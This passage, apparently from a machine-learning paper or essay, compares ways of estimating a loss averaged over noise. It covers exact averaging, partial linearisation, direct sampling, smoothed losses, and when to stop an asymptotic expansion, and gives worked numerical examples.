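If the noise distribution is known, it may be possible to average over it exactly, as with Adam's gradient signs or the chi-squared variances in batch normalisation. A partial expansion often works too. If a classifier's score is nearly linear in the noise but its loss is not, one can linearise only the score, which then has Gaussian noise of known variance, and average the loss over that noise with a one-dimensional numerical integral. For the undecided logistic classifier with noise of standard deviation 3, this gives the correct 1.39, whereas the second-order expansion gives 1.82. This method does not help if the score is strongly curved.

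Direct sampling makes no assumption about the shape of the loss. The pairs used to test the formula already provide an estimate of the true average, and each new pair requires two evaluations of the loss. The equivalent for questions about a whole run is to train several branches from a checkpoint, as Merrill and colleagues did for batch size. Each branch used only a third of a percent of their 600-billion-token training budget.

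Another option is to treat the average over the noise as a new, smoothed loss. The zeroth-order methods for fine-tuning effectively minimise such a loss. Evolution strategies, which train from a population of perturbed models, do too, as Chaubard and colleagues note. One can also smooth over most of the noise and expand only in the rest. For the cosine at σ = 2, averaging exactly over three quarters of the variance and expanding to second order in the last quarter gives 0.112. The true value is 0.135, and expanding to second order in all of the noise gives −1.

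A smoothed loss is misleading for training without noise, because the ripples that smoothing removes still affect that training. On a rippled test surface, Granziol and Juarev chose step sizes from either the curvature at each point or the averaged curvature, and only the step sizes based on the curvature at each point led to convergence.

Adding the next term helps if it is much smaller than the term before it. It can be estimated from the slope of the variance plot, without fourth derivatives. For the joint loss at s = 1, it changes the estimate from 0.5 to 0.375, much closer to the true value of 0.393. At s = 6, it changes the estimate from 3 to −1.5, which increases the error because the true value is 0.95. The form ½s/(1 + s/4) has the same first two terms but levels off, and gives 0.4 at s = 1 and 1.2 at s = 6. The usual rule for an asymptotic series is to stop before the terms begin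 to grow. If the next term is as large as the second-order term, the noise is too large for the series, and sampling is safer.
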